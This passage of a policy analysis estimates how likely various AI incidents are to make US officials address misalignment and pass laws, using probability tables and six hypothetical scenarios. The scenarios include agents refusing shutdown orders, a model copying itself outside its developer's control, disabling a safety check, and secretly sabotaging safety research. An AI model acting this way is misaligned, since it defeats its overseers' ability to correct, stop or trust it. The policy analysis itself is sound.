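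That is close to the 5% starting estimate, but it doesn't support it, since other invented numbers would have given another answer. The example is more useful for showing what happens when one number changes:

| Invented case | Learn | Hold | Blame | Adoption | Agenda | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.054 |
| Better evidence of misalignment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.097 |
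| A finished bill with powerful sponsors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.108 |

Better evidence and a better bill would raise the chance of a law by similar amounts, and together they would raise it to about 19%. Only better evidence would also make misalignment more likely to reach the government agenda, so someone who mainly wants officials to take the problem seriously should fund investigators before lobbyists.

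Raising the lowest probability matters most. Making certain that officials learn of the hospital incident would raise the chance of law only from 5.4% to 6%. There might be only a 5% chance that officials ever learn of the agent that switched off a safety check on its developer's own computers. If so, that incident has at most a 5% chance of reaching the agenda, however alarming the log is.

The Hugging Face break-in gives a rough check on the adoption figure. The answer to each of the first three questions was yes, so the 20% estimate for that incident covers adoption alone.

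Many of the same politicians will respond to the next incident. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members at a House hearing on 2 December 2026 suggested existing laws might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats wanted new rules and investigations of AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it had. Democrats will control the committees from January, but the president could veto a bill. An adoption figure between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for most incidents.

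### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer if each one is conditional on those before it. In practice, people tend to estimate them as if they were independent, which can make the answer far too low or far too high.

Suppose half of all incidents are clear-cut and half are murky. A clear-cut incident has a 0.9 chance of holding attention, and misalignment has a 0.9 chance of getting the blame. For a murky one both chances are 0.1. Each probability averages 0.5, so a forecaster who multiplies the averages gets 0.25. The true chance of both is:

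$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.41$$

Now suppose that half of all incidents are deadly and half are harmless. The deadly ones hold attention but send officials after a criminal, and the harmless ones are plainly misalignment but bore everybody. The averages are still 0.5, but the true chance is much lower:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.09$$

Some AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit this second pattern, such as the blackmail test and the Chinese hacking campaign. A forecaster should therefore picture one specific incident and answer the questions in order, considering each time what the earlier answers imply.

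A figure like 0.054 also looks more exact than it is. Suppose the forecaster would accept anything from 0.8 to 0.95 for learning, 0.6 to 0.9 for attention, 0.3 to 0.7 for blame and 0.05 to 0.25 for adoption. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.7% and multiplying the high ends gives 15%, a twentyfold difference. The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower, but even one decimal place overstates the precision. Breaking a forecast into many steps can also bias it downward, because people hesitate to write down 0.98 even when they should, and eight steps at 0.8 each multiply to only 17%.

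The formula leaves out some routes to law, so it gives too low a chance for remedies that would help with misalignment but could pass for other reasons. For example, Congress could require a working off switch after a criminal attack that nobody blamed on misalignment, and developers would then have to make their agents stop on command. Similarly, the fuel tank rule adopted after TWA Flight 800 worked regardless of what had caused the spark.

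Finally, each incident changes the odds that later ones will put misalignment on the agenda. In November 2026, 26 members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's similar incidents. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, though the White House opposes regulation. The caucus plans to have developers and independent experts brief members, so more of them should already know what to ask when the next incident happens.

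In the invented hospital example, suppose the incident leads to no law but raises the chance of adoption after the next one from 0.15 to 0.25. The chance that the next incident leads to a law is then 0.36 × 0.25, or 9%. But people could instead get used to disobedient agents. If the chance of holding attention fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of adoption stayed at 0.15, the chance of a law would be 2.7%.

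Some evidence suggests that near misses have this second effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from events in which luck prevented a disaster, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Officials who saw three agents escape without doing damage could easily conclude that such escapes are harmless.

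### What officials suspect first

The probability of blame is the hardest of the four to estimate from the past, because there have been few cases of misalignment. Simulated crises offer some help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

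In all four exercises, the players began by asking who had attacked and whether China was involved. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. These responses were incompatible. Some measures made sense whoever had attacked, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

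The measures that are appropriate whatever the cause make sense in an emergency, but officials could use them to deal with a misaligned agent without ever discussing misalignment. They would protect the power stations first, and much of the money and attention might be gone by the time investigators found the cause.

The exercises drew on a limited range of players, with 17 current or former government officials among the 50 and analysts making up the rest. The organisers also told the players the true cause after a week, whereas real investigators might need months. Still, the players' early suspicion of a foreign government is telling, because they had come to an exercise about advanced AI.

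The outages of November 2026 show that real officials can also suspect AI first. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five days in which Microsoft's email failed worldwide, the FAA grounded flights across the country, and JPMorgan Chase's systems went down for hours. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he believed AI was behind the failures, a theory he had heard from a technology industry contact he would not name. He also said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave a cause that didn't involve AI.

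Two days later, the director of national intelligence told a House hearing that these were separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). AI did play an indirect part in some of them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages and another at the National Security Agency to botched repairs (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had been finding security flaws so fast that technicians were rushing out fixes without fully testing them.

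None of this was misalignment, so officials were right not to blame misalignment. But after a real failure by a misaligned agent, "somebody installed a bad update" would be a familiar and believable explanation. An independent investigator could test that explanation. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a proposal for such an investigator that same week. If the bill passes, officials should be more likely to blame the right cause for every later incident.

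### Six plausible failures

The ranges below are judgements about the United States in early 2027. Multiplying the low ends of the first three probabilities gives the low end of the agenda range, and multiplying their high ends gives the high end. The law range is calculated the same way but also includes the probability of adoption. Results are rounded, and events are ordered by the midpoint of their agenda ranges.

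| Event | Learn | Hold | Blame | Agenda | Adoption | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a hospital or power network, with no attacker | 0.95–1 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.4–0.7 | 30–65% | 0.15–0.3 | 5–20% |
| A model runs outside its developer's control for weeks, with little damage | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–0.85 | 0.7–0.9 | 30–70% | 0.1–0.25 | 3–17% |
| A government's own AI system disobeys orders | 0.7–0.95 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–0.8 | 20–70% | 0.15–0.35 | 3–24% |
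| Trading agents cause a market collapse | About 1 | 0.9–1 | 0.05–0.2 | 5–20% | 0.1–0.2 | 0.5–4% |
| A company finds that its model sabotaged safety research | 0.3–0.6 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 2–16% | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–3% |
| Criminals use AI in a deadly biological or cyber attack | About 1 | 0.95–1 | 0.02–0.1 | 2–10% | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–2% |

Even the first three events have at most about a 50% chance of putting misalignment on the agenda. They count as likely to move misalignment because, if officials take up an issue afterwards, it will probably be misalignment.

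### Events likely to move misalignment

**An agent shuts down a hospital or power network.** Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's electricity cuts the supply to several wards overnight, without having been hacked, and patients die. Officials would hear about it within hours, and the deaths would be sudden, close to home and easy to picture. The only serious doubt is whether blame would follow.

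The closest precedent is the first 737 MAX crash, in which software overrode the pilots and suspicion fell on them. At the hospital, it would probably fall on a technician or a recent update. Homeland Security would probably speak first, as it did in November, but the health department would also claim authority over an incident at a hospital, and the Energy Department over one in a power network. Each agency would propose remedies it already knew, such as backup generators and spare capacity. Those would save lives the next time but also let officials put off asking why the agent did it.

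The most important fact would be whether staff had ordered the agent to restore the power. If the records show that it received the order and refused, the chance of blaming misalignment could rise above 0.7. If a broken sensor led the agent to treat the wards as empty, the incident was a malfunction, and the chance should fall almost to zero.

**A model runs outside its developer's control for weeks.** Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers, and its developer needs five weeks to find and delete every copy. The model has used some stolen computing time and done little else. Officials might never hear of it if the developer told no one, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to report a loss of control that injures nobody. But the people whose computers the model had used would have a reason to complain.

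The precedent here is Three Mile Island, which also killed nobody and frightened people partly because they didn't know how it would end. A five-week search would give reporters something new every few days. A clear beginning would also help, but the escape might not have one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. If it does, there would be no single day on which it became news.

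Officials might first suppose that a foreign government had stolen the model, since a stolen copy on somebody else's computer would look much the same from outside as one that had escaped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that combined ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company with signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

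The developer could also deny that it had lost control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A recovery that took a rich company five weeks of work might not qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) avoids this all-or-nothing choice by grading loss of control by severity and persistence. Legislators who used a graded definition could accept that little harm had occurred and still ask why the model was loose for so long.

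Homeland Security, which the kill switch bill would put in charge of shutdowns, would be the agency most likely to claim the problem, though the Energy Department would have a rival claim under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The judgement depends most on whether the developer could have ended the episode whenever it chose. If engineers had watched the model throughout and could have switched it off on the first day, they could call it an experiment that ran too long, but the episode would be hard to dismiss if they had tried to stop it and failed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work once a system has gained control of substantial resources, and five weeks of failed attempts to stop the model would make that warning much more believable.

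**A government's own AI system disobeys orders.** Suppose a system that schedules military supply flights keeps sending aircraft after being ordered to stand down, and no one is hurt. This incident has the widest range in the table because the result depends on which officials find out. The officers in charge would know at once, but they might not tell the defence secretary, who might not tell Congress.

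If an AI system disobeyed a general, misalignment could reach senior officials without any public attention, because the person affected would have the power to act. Officials would probably first suspect an enemy hacker or an officer who had given a confusing order. The Pentagon would claim jurisdiction and try to keep it. After the Washington collision, the closest precedent, the Pentagon first supported the main safety bill and then helped to defeat it.

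Governments also have a political reason to stay silent. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated crises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a model that the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed. Ministers would have even more to admit if their own system had disobeyed them.

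On the other hand, a president can order changes to the government's systems without waiting for Congress, so the top of the adoption range is higher than for the other events. The bill for a review board came with proposed safeguards for federal AI agents, so some of the drafting has begun. Such an order would probably cover only the government's own systems, and the developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else. Publicity would change the judgement most. If the system belonged to a civilian agency and kept withholding pensions after being ordered to resume payments, the incident would be much harder to keep secret, and the low end of the range would rise considerably.

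### Events likely to move a different issue

**Trading agents cause a market collapse.** Suppose agents at dozens of firms sell at the same time, and share prices fall by a fifth in an afternoon and don't recover. People with pensions would notice the losses. This would be a far worse version of the Flash Crash, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would take charge of the response before the markets reopened. They already have rules on trading pauses and would probably tighten them.

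The most likely misreading is that somebody rigged the market, and prosecutors would spend years looking for that person. But misalignment may not be the right explanation either. If each agent did what its owner wanted and the harm came from their combined actions, better market rules would be a proper response, and it would be wrong to call them an evasion.

The judgement would change if records showed that the agents had hidden trades from their own firms, or had agreed together to ignore loss limits. Bank executives who had lost control of their trading would make unusually powerful witnesses for a law on misalignment. This possibility is the main reason the blame range reaches 0.2.

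**Criminals use AI in a deadly attack.** A small group might use a model to make a disease more infectious, or to shut down a city's water supply, killing hundreds of people. This event is the most likely to produce some kind of law, but the least likely to put misalignment on the agenda. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused petrol shortages on the American East Coast but killed nobody, and the government still issued binding security orders to pipeline companies within three weeks. After hundreds of deaths, officials would probably act faster and go further.

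The FBI would take the case, along with the health agencies if the weapon was a disease. Judging by the RAND exercises, officials would first have to rule out a foreign government. Once they had found the criminals, they would be right to blame misuse, so the low figure for blaming misalignment doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

The European exercises suggest what officials would do next. Participants spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Their proposals included limits on who could use the model and better protection for infrastructure. Then the organisers introduced an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, and the government lost most of the influence it had over the first developer. A law passed in these conditions would regulate access to models,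 and could leave developers free to train models that disobey them.

Misalignment could come back into consideration if the attacks continued after the police had arrested everyone involved, because people would have to ask who or what was still giving the orders.

### An event likely to be ignored

**A company finds that its model sabotaged safety research.** Suppose a developer uses a model to help test whether its successors are safe, and engineers discover that it has been secretly corrupting the results for months. Although no customer has been harmed, many researchers would find this more frightening than a power cut, because developers increasingly depend on AI to check other AI, and every earlier result would be in doubt.

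Officials would probably hear little about a model sabotaging research. SB 53 might require a report, but the company would first decide whether it did, and the report would be confidential. The most likely misreading is that the model was bad at research, and it may be hard to tell sabotage from incompetence without running the same work many times.

No federal agency has the power to take charge. The most natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models in cooperation with their developers. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the office a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill became law, the office would mostly give advice.

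The closest precedent is the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, which those involved took as proof that the system could manage on its own. The company could make the same claim here, since its engineers found the sabotage and repeated the research. How it describes the incident may matter as much as the facts. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful if they see it as one that almost happened.

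A company has a strong incentive to tell the first version, so officials would probably need to hear the second from somebody else. That could be an engineer who resigned and published the evidence, as Jacob Coxon did with his warnings, or a second company that searched its own records and found the same thing. Either would raise both the chance that officials learn of the incident and the chance that it holds attention. With 0.95 for learning, 0.6 for attention and 0.8 for blame, the chance of reaching the agenda would be about 46%, roughly the same as for the hospital.
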